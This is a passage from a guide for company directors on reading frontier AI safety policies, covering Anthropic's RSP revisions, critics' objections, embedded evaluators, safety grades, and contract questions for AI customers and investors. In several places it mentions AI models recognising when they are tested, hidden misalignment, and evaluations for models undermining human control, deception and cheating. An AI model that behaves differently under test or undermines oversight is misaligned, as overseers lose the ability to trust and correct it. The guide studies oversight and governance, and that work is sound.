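| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but the ASL-3 security standard covers fewer attackers | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; delays only in stated situations that depend on competitors | None needed |

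Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. Executives could approve interim measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those didn't work, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until ASL-3 security was in place.

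The exception was in a footnote, so a director who read only the main text would have thought the promise was unconditional. It applied if another developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

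On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3, it narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a foreign state had compromised. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights, so the standard now excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

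Anthropic argued that the threat didn't justify protection against these employees. It said the danger from known weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through someone bypassing the filters than through an employee stealing the weights. That argument is reasonable, but there may have been another reason. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had expected ASL-3 to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he thought would have been unrealistic in the time available. A board asked to approve a change like this should find out whether management thinks the protection is unnecessary or has run out of time to build it.

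### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic argued publicly that if it paused alone, it would only hand the lead to less careful developers. It also said that two of its hopes had failed. It had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about the risks, but the test results were too ambiguous. It had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too difficult for one company, but the American government had moved towards prioritising competitiveness instead.

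Karnofsky knows the subject unusually well because he worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company's success.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then, and he saw no way to achieve that without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. Anthropic might spend a long time unable to show whether its models were safe or dangerous. If it stopped during that period, he thought, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors would find it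 easier to recruit staff and raise money.

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Any board that attaches a severe penalty to a test result gives the people running the test a reason to avoid that result, so it should make sure that the testers don't answer to anyone who would bear the penalty.

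He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable, saying that a runner goes faster by chasing a personal best than a world record. Staff would try to meet such goals because missing them would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews.

Anthropic publicly describes a collective action problem, in which developers might all prefer to slow down together but none gains by slowing down alone. Karnofsky disagrees in one respect, because he thought some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. A shared rule that companies can verify might be enough if Anthropic is right, but a government would have to force some companies to comply if Karnofsky is.

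### What the critics answered

Most critics accepted that the old promise was impractical but objected that Anthropic had let people rely on it. Mowshowitz collected many of their arguments in April. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By his account, some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights against state-backed hackers.

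When a critic said the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were printed in bold on the second page. Later, in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

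Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also conceded that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression but had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

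Chris Painter of METR had a different worry about losing the old thresholds, which could at least have set off an alarm. Without them, he told *Time*, danger might build up slowly, with no single moment when anyone felt they had to act.

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, and later became more positive. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission, together with the new Risk Reports and Roadmap. They also worried that other companies would copy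 the weaker promises without the extra transparency, and thought that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Anthropic's six-week pause of 30 November 2026 has since tested both views. It came after months of security incidents, and the policy did not require it, so it is evidence more about Anthropic's leaders than about the policy.

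### Proposals for shared limits

Both companies have since proposed limits that would also apply to their competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that in September, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards to limit the speed of progress in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where interests overlap.

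In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace of development. One possible speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

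On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up. The first check would be whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published how its own models' scores changed over time.

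A rule like this would address the collective action problem, because each company would know what its rivals had to do. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass it. OpenAI also has not settled who would review the evidence or who could order a pause.

Companies can also ask for rules that suit them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. Until a shared limit becomes law, a director should treat these proposals as lobbying positions. They show what a company says it would accept, and the board can ask which parts management is willing to adopt now.

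### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic largely evaluates itself. METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows why an outside reader is useful even when the company's conclusion is correct.

In that review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Besides the problems with the staff survey's sample and framing, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

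But METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6 itself by then, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a major field of research. Anthropic had reached the right answer with poor evidence. Relying on such evidence may do little harm when the risk is very low, but the same method could miss a danger in a stronger model.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what was wrong before the company fixed it. A board that receives only a corrected report can't see this, so directors should also ask for the reviewers' first comments.

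### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a model mainly just before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do serious damage inside the company months earlier. Such tests could not have caught the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can check these procedures by testing the model alone. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

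In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and work with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements.

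| Evaluator | Company | People and time | What they examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, with no fixed end | Safety practices and risks, using internal tools | Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
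| Transluce | OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | The same |

The details of the OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. This matters because a favourable report is weak evidence if the reader doesn't know what the company withheld from the evaluator.

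Both companies delivered less than their chief executives had first announced. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

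Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators could publish without the company's editorial control. A month later, Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto reports by METR, one of the evaluators. METR's November assessment of Anthropic listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not, so readers knew where the gaps were.

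Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it.

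Anthropic's employees know many people in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Karnofsky gave this as one reason why Anthropic had not yet made outside review compulsory for most reports.

Six evaluators who can use the company's internal tools are likely to find problems that an outsider with a finished report would miss. Because directors can stop a release and the evaluators can't, the board should meet the evaluators without management present. Management should also need the board's consent to end the evaluators' access or to require a redaction they dispute.

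### The risks a policy leaves out

Responsible Scaling Policies deal with catastrophic risks, so a director of a company that buys AI services cannot rely on them to cover most of the risks in an ordinary contract. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, left misinformation, hateful behaviour and fraud to Anthropic's Usage Policy.

An AI supplier could keep every promise in its frontier safety policy and still serve a hospital badly. Suppose the hospital uses the supplier's model to summarise patients' notes. The model could leave out an allergy, perform worse on notes about patients who speak little English, and be unavailable for most of a Monday. The supplier could also store the notes for longer than the hospital expected.

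| Risk to the buyer | Why the policy doesn't settle it | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Thresholds describe the most dangerous things a model can do, not how often it makes mistakes | A trial on the buyer's own work, with staff checking the results |
| Privacy | Protecting the weights does not necessarily protect customer data | Contract terms on storage and use of data, and independent security audits |
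| Bias | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no capability threshold for it | A comparison of results for different groups of people |
| Outages | The policy does not promise a reliable service | The supplier's record, compensation terms and a tested alternative |
| Ordinary misuse, such as fraud by an employee | The harm is usually far too small to count as catastrophic | The Usage Policy, and the buyer's own access controls and records |

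Work on catastrophic risk can compete with work on ordinary security and privacy. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic had concentrated so much on protecting model weights that it invested too little in the many small improvements that make a company generally secure. The safety of a customer's data may depend more on those improvements. Monitoring for weapons requests also means scanning customers' conversations and sometimes storing them, so a supplier with stronger safeguards against misuse may offer less privacy. A buyer should ask how long the supplier keeps flagged conversations and who can read them.

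A policy is similarly limited as a guide for investors. It may help a pension fund judge whether a developer could cause a disaster, but it reveals little about copyright claims, dependence on a few large customers, or whether the company can pay for its data centres.

### Grades for policies

Several groups have graded AI companies on safety, and these grades are attractive to a busy board. But the groups measure different things, and they gave all the grades below before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

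*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a late 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the text of twelve policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

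The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, looks at companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, including their policies, governance and the harm their current products do. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest overall grade. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

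*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, August 2025) came closest to measuring conduct. It scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they were keeping eight promises they had made to the American government in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

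A zero in that study means that the authors found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. A company's score therefore depends on what it discloses as well as how well it behaves. A company can improve its SaferAI score, by contrast, by rewriting its policy without changing anything it does.

A company can receive a high grade while one of its safeguards is failing. When the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its joint highest grade, Anthropic's biological weapons filters had been off for tens of thousands of contractors for more than six months. Anthropic didn't know this, so no grader could have known it either.

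To find out whether grades predict conduct, researchers would need to fix the grades in advance and then count failures in the same way at every company. Otherwise, companies that look harder for problems and publish more of them would appear worse than companies that keep quiet. Even then, with only twelve companies, the correlation between grades and later conduct would have to be about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a real but moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

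The better evidence that a policy can change conduct comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to weapons requests without something very similar to the RSP. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap and fast, while other staff dealt with complaints from blocked customers and requests for exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal backed by the leadership made it harder for them to neglect the work. He was less sure that the result justified all the effort. This is one insider's account of a project he worked on, but unlike a grade, it describes how a policy could work in practice.

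### When a promise is worth believing

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who was only pretending would lose too much by taking it. A promise can be a costly signal, but a careless company that makes one can later keep it or break it, whichever does the company less harm. The promise therefore separates careful companies from careless ones only if a careless company would lose more than it gains from being believed, whether it keeps the promise or breaks it.

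Suppose a promise to pause is worth $50 million to a company in goodwill, recruitment and sales. Keeping it would cost a careful company $20 million, because it would do most of the work anyway, and a careless one $200 million. If breaking the promise costs only $5 million in embarrassment, the careless company will make it and break it later. Outsiders then can't use the promise to tell the two companies apart, because both make it. If breaking it costs $100 million, the careless company would lose money whether it kept the promise or broke it, so it won't make one, while the careful company still gains $30 million by making the promise and keeping it.

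Anthropic's promise to pause looks closer to the kind a company can easily break. It helped with recruitment, and dropping it brought a great deal of criticism but no penalty. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint is, in effect, that the company kept the benefits after it withdrew the promise. Legal duties, customer contracts and statements in a share prospectus all make a promise harder to break without consequences. So does precise wording, because outsiders can easily tell whether a company met a numerical target by a certain date, but can argue for years about whether it made "a significant effort".

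Money that a company has already given up is more convincing than a promise. In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record with a list of decisions that gave up money, which Mowshowitz discussed. The list included Anthropic's strict biological filters, its delay of Claude Mythos, its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who pointed to the rewritten RSP, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use.

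Mowshowitz agreed that the actions Amodei cited had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. A director can likewise ask whether the company had other reasons for the pause of 30 November. The pause delayed a valuable product, but regulators were already investigating the industry's security failures, so a company that cared only about its legal position might also have waited.

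An expensive safeguard also shows only that a company was willing to pay for it. Anthropic's biological filters used computing power and annoyed legitimate customers, yet they were off for its contractors for eleven months. A director who wants evidence of good governance could ask management which safety decision last cost the company significant money, and who has since checked that the safeguard works.

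## How can a director without technical training read a policy?

A director can read a frontier safety policy in about an hour without knowing how a model works. Most of the text is about who must do what, by when and with whose approval. Directors regularly read documents like that. They can leave the technical parts to advisers once they know which promises depend on those parts.

Many boards could use help reading these policies. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) surveyed about 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, and 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% a year earlier. Respondents were rating their own boards, so these figures partly measure confidence. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, found in its 2025 survey of public companies that 62% of boards set aside time to discuss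 AI, but only 27% had written AI oversight into a committee's charter.

Published guidance for boards focuses on how their own organisations use technology. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership* (2020) came out three years before the first frontier safety policy. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute, covers roles, skills, controls and monitoring. NACD's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (2024) is about overseeing technology in general. A customer's board should start with this guidance because it covers the everyday risks that frontier safety policies leave out. But it doesn't explain how to read a developer's capability thresholds, or what to do when the developer rewrites them.

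### An hour with the document

Anthropic's current policy is 21 pages long, and the last four are mostly a log of past changes. The main text of OpenAI's framework ends on page 13. A director who reads selectively needs no more than an hour for either document.

| Minutes | What to read | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The title page, and the web page where the company publishes the policy | The version, the date it took effect, and any newer announcements |
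| 10 | The section on governance | Who approves releases, and who can change the policy |
| 10 | The change log and the latest redline | Every change that makes a duty lighter |
| 25 | The three or four commitments that matter most to this board | Answers to the six questions below |
| 10 | The summary and limitations in the latest risk report or system card | What the company is least sure of |

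For each commitment, the director answers six questions in a line or two:

1. What triggers it? It could be a date, an event, or someone's opinion of a model or a competitor.
2. Who judges whether the trigger has happened? Phrases such as "we determine" usually mean the company does.
3. What must follow, and by when?
4. What exceptions apply? These may be in a footnote or an appendix.
5. What evidence will outsiders see?
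6. Who can change the text, and when must they publish the change?

If the answer isn't in the policy, the director should write "not stated" and move on. At the end of the hour, those entries make a good list of questions for management.

### How to weigh the verbs

How firm a promise is depends more on the verb after "will" than on "will" itself. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses both "will publish," which commits the company to publishing something, and "will strive," which commits it only to trying.

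| Wording | What Anthropic is offering | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Will publish" Risk Reports | An act with a deadline | No report by the deadline |
| "Will strive" to avoid weakening a Roadmap goal just because it can't meet it | An effort | Evidence that it didn't try |
| "Will aim" to minimise redactions | An intention | Very little that an outsider could prove |
| "Expect" to keep meeting its recommendations on known weapons | A forecast | Nothing, since a forecast can simply turn out wrong |
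| "Would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | A willingness to think about it | Nothing that an outsider could see |
| "Recommendations" for the industry | Advice | Nothing |

A director can test a commitment by trying to name the day on which the company would have broken it. This is possible for the commitment on Risk Reports but not for the one on redactions.

Two documents can also use different verbs for the same work. The policy's table states that Anthropic "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state, with records of all critical AI development. In the Roadmap, Anthropic is "moving toward" that state and aims to establish the records. Because the table only summarises plans from elsewhere, the director should rely on the Roadmap's weaker wording.

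Anthropic sometimes states how confident it is that it will meet a goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had moderate confidence in its goal of outperforming outside testers and met it almost three months early. It had high confidence in parts of its goal on Claude's constitution, but later retired that goal partly unmet. Two goals are too few to judge Anthropic's forecasting, but they are a reason not to treat "high confidence" as a promise.

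A director also needs to read the words for probability in Risk Reports carefully. In August, Anthropic concluded that undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" in its models. Of its four lines of evidence, two alone made such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four independent lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. But if several depend on the same assumption, such as that models rarely recognise tests, an error in that assumption could weaken all of those at once. A director doesn't need to understand the experiments to ask which assumptions the lines of evidence share.

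### How to read a change log and a redline

A change log is the company's own list of what it changed and why. A redline is a copy of the policy that marks every deletion and insertion. A director should read the log first, then check the redline for anything the company played down in the log, starting with the deletions.

Companies can describe an important change in mild terms. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" to a footnote, but the change meant that its security no longer had to protect the model weights from the employees best placed to steal them. On its web page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research.

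A reader may also learn the purpose of a change from the log but not its direction. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision made the threshold harder to cross, but a reader can't tell that from the phrase.

The simplest way to read a revised policy is to mark each change as heavier, lighter or neutral for the company. Anthropic listed five main changes in version 3.4. Three were lighter: the threshold for automated research became harder to cross, fewer employees receive the full Risk Report, and a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. One was neutral, clarifying that several reviewers can divide a report between them. The only heavier change was a duty to disclose redactions, and Anthropic wrote that its previous report already did so. Each change has a sensible explanation, but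 marking them this way shows a director that most made the policy lighter.

Directors should also notice when a company loosens a rule after failing to meet it. When Anthropic disclosed its late round of tests in 2024, it also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be right, but the board should hear about the missed deadline and the new rule together.

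A redline isn't always available. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page listed one for each of the three small revisions made that spring but none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite. A redline of a rewrite would be hard to read anyway, so it is better to compare the opening sentences, which takes a minute and shows the most important change. Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 opens by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

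### Four clauses worked through

Anthropic writes that it "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". This requirement took effect on 24 February 2026, and the August report came out on the 14th, so it was on time. The next is due by 14 February 2027. A director can check these dates without technical training, but a report published on time can still be poor.

In the second clause, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The promise depends on what counts as "imminently" developing a highly capable model, "clear evidence" that no competitor will "soon" have one, a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and a "significant lead". Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for Anthropic, interprets all five phrases. A different judge could reach a different conclusion. METR, for example, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models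 had crossed the relevant threshold by 15 July, almost four months before Anthropic declared it met.

The third is a promise of effort. Anthropic "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its Risk Reports. It does not promise a review here, or even to ask for one. But a few lines later, a sentence beginning "At a minimum" requires Anthropic to complete a review in certain narrow cases. When a director finds a promise of effort, it is worth checking whether a minimum follows and recording it as a separate commitment. METR has reviewed parts of two Risk Reports, so Anthropic has been making the effort, but future managers could do much less without breaking the promise.

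In its clause, OpenAI also promises that if it decides a release needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model independently "when available and feasible." OpenAI could avoid outside testing by deciding that the release doesn't need deeper testing, that no suitable tester is available, or that testing isn't feasible. Outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but OpenAI might have kept this promise even if they hadn't.

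| | Anthropic: Risk Reports | Anthropic: clear lead | Anthropic: outside review | OpenAI: outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar | A highly capable model, now or imminently, and no close competitor | None; the effort is continuous | A release that needs deeper testing |
| Who judges it | Anyone | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What must follow, and by when | A report within six months of the last | A strong safety argument, with delay as needed; no fixed date | Work toward regular reviews; no date | Independent evaluation; no date |
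| Exceptions | None for the deadline | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | None needed, since it promises only effort | No tester available, or testing not feasible |
| What outsiders see | The report, with redactions | No finding that it must publish | Any reviews that become public | The scope of testing for major releases, possibly summarised |
| Who can change the text | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; published by the day it takes effect | The same | The same | OpenAI, after review by its Safety Advisory Group; no deadline for publication |
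| How far to rely on it | For punctuality | Only with a written finding from management | As a statement of direction | Ask for the testers' names and dates |

### Questions for the developer's own directors

A good answer usually includes a name, a date or a number that the director can check later, while an evasive one tends to describe the company's attitude. The developer's own directors are in the strongest position because they can ask for the internal document behind any answer.

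| Question | A good answer might sound like | An evasive answer might sound like |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment are we most likely to miss next? | "The central records, due in January. Two systems still aren't connected. The head of security will update you on the 12th." | "We're on track across the board." |
| What test result would convince you that this model had crossed the threshold? | "A score above 85%, or two experts completing the task with its help. We wrote that down before testing." | "We look at everything in the round." |
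| Which recent change to the policy made our duties lighter? | "The new baseline. Under the old wording we might have crossed already, and this memo explains why we changed it." | "Those were just clarifications." |
| When did we last check that the filters work for every group of users? | "On Tuesday. We tested 31 routes, including contractors, and one failed. We closed it the same day." | "Our filters are among the best in the industry." |
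| Which limitation in the Risk Report worries you most? | "Models may recognise our tests more often than we think. If so, our second and fourth arguments are much weaker." | "The report sets out all the limitations." |

Knowing that the score is 85% helps a director because management then can't quietly choose a different score after seeing the result. The director doesn't need to know whether 85% is the right score, and can ask an outside expert to judge that.

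Management will sometimes have a good reason to be vague, especially when the evidence is uncertain. "We don't know, and we'll have the next result in March" is a good answer, and the director should write down the month so they can follow up.

### Questions for a customer's directors

A director whose company is a customer usually hears from the supplier's sales staff, who may never have read the policy. It is better to send questions in advance, ask for written replies, and have the important replies copied into the contract.

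| Question | A good answer might sound like | An evasive answer might sound like |
|---|---|---|
| Could your safeguards block our normal work? | "We ran 2,000 of your own requests and blocked nine. Here they are, and this is how to apply for an exemption." | "That's extremely rare." |
| How long will this model stay available? | "Until at least June 2028, with 180 days' notice after that. It's in clause 14." | "We have no plans to retire it." |
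| Who can read our data if your systems flag it? | "A trained team of about 40 people, for up to 30 days. We log each time they open it." | "We take privacy very seriously." |
| What happens to us if you delay your next model? | "Nothing changes. Your price and service don't depend on it." | "We're very excited about the roadmap." |
| Will you tell us if a safeguard we rely on fails? | "Within 72 hours of confirming it, even if we've already fixed it." | "We publish regular transparency reports." |

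The last evasive answer may be true, but public reports come out on their own schedule. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, had been off for contractors, and its customers learned this about four months after the company fixed the problem.

### Questions for an investor's directors

A director of an investment fund will usually question the fund's managers first, and the managers may need to ask the developer. Investors in Anthropic also have the share prospectus, which companies write with more legal care than a safety policy. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives shareholders notice that safety may sometimes come before profit.

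Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz still thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He estimated that the company had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. A long pause would be very expensive with bills of that size, so a fund needs its own estimate of what a safety promise could cost.

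| Question | A good answer might sound like | An evasive answer might sound like |
|---|---|---|
| What would a six-month delay to the next model do to our holding? | "We estimate a fall of 15 to 30%. The company could still pay its suppliers." | "Safety and growth go hand in hand." |
| Do the policy, the latest Risk Report and the prospectus agree? | "Not on the research threshold. The company has explained the difference, and we've asked for its forecast." | "The lawyers have reviewed everything." |
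| What could we do if the company dropped a commitment we cared about? | "We can't outvote the founders. We'd write to the board, and sell if we got no answer by June." | "We engage constructively with all our companies." |
| Does our case for owning the shares assume that the company will break its policy? | "Our growth forecast assumes a release every four months. One delay would already put us below it." | "We don't take a view on that." |

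In its prospectus filing of 10 November, Anthropic also told investors to expect further reports on its research threshold, as Zinner noted. A fund manager can set a date to check for those reports and ask for them if they haven't appeared.

### A hospital group with one supplier

Suppose a hospital group plans to use one company's model to summarise patients' notes, draft discharge letters and sort incoming messages. The supplier has a frontier safety policy like Anthropic's. The group's directors are fairly impressed by its rules on biological weapons, but they also look for rules on what could go wrong on an ordinary ward. Anthropic's policy has no terms on how reliably the service must run, how long a model must remain available, or how the company must store customers' data, so the hospital group has to get those by contract.

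Patient data is the most urgent concern. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", meaning it does not keep their conversations. But in February 2026 it wrote that offering this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect, and that it wanted better principles for deciding which customers should get it. By May it had started a major project to change its data retention for certain future models for safety reasons. Mowshowitz listed data retention among customers' problems with Claude Fable.

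A hospital that signs up for zero retention today can't assume it will get the same terms with the next model. The contract should state the retention period for each model the hospital uses, and let the hospital stay on its current model if a new one has worse terms. Privacy law also requires an American hospital to have a "business associate agreement" with a supplier that handles patient information, and a European one to have a data processing contract.

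Next, the directors should work out how much notice they need before the supplier retires a model. Suppose it takes 30 days to choose and connect a replacement, 60 days to run it alongside the old one while doctors compare the results, and 30 days to fix problems and retrain staff. The hospital then needs 120 days' notice. If the supplier gives only 60, the hospital will spend two months either without a model or with one that its doctors haven't finished checking.

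Reading a promise about reliability also takes some arithmetic. A service that must be available 99.5% of the time can be down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and one at 99.9% for about 43 minutes. Those 3.6 hours could all fall on one Monday morning, so the hospital should ask for a limit on the length of any single outage as well as a monthly average. The usual remedy is a small refund, which won't help a doctor waiting for a summary.

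Safeguards could interrupt the service too. A filter meant to stop biological weapons might block questions from the infectious disease team. The hospital can check for this before signing by running a few thousand typical requests, with patients' details removed, and having the supplier explain each refusal. If the team needs an exemption, it should have one before the system goes live.

A pause is probably less of a threat than it sounds. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic's pause of 30 November applied to new models, so a hospital using an existing one could have carried on. Planning around a model that doesn't exist yet is riskier. If the group has promised to close its transcription department when the next version arrives, the hospital will have to cope with any delay, whether it lasts six weeks or six months.

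| What the hospital needs | What to put in the contract | What to check before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of patient data | Retention period, who can read flagged notes, no use for training, and the right to refuse worse terms | An independent security audit |
| Time to change models | At least 120 days' notice, and no silent replacement of the model | How long the supplier kept its last three models available |
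| A reliable service | A monthly minimum, a limit on single outages, and a telephone number that someone answers at night | The record of outages over the past year |
| Accuracy | The right to test every new version, and to return to the old one if results get worse | A trial on the hospital's own notes, with results for different groups of patients |
| Safeguards that allow medical work | A deadline for deciding on exemptions | A trial by the infectious disease and toxicology teams |
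| News of failures | Notice within 72 hours of a confirmed failure that affects the hospital | Examples of notices sent to other customers |
| A way out | The right to leave without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms, with help moving data and prompts | A working connection to a second supplier |

A large supplier may refuse some of this, especially for a small customer. The board then has to decide how much to depend on the model. It could use the model for discharge letters, which staff can write themselves if the model is unavailable, but not for urgent messages until a second supplier's model has passed the same trial.

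Even a supplier that agrees to everything can fail, and a contract only settles who pays if it does. The hospital should switch the model off for a morning every few months to see whether the wards can cope. If they can't, the group isn't ready to depend on the model.

### When to hire outside expertise

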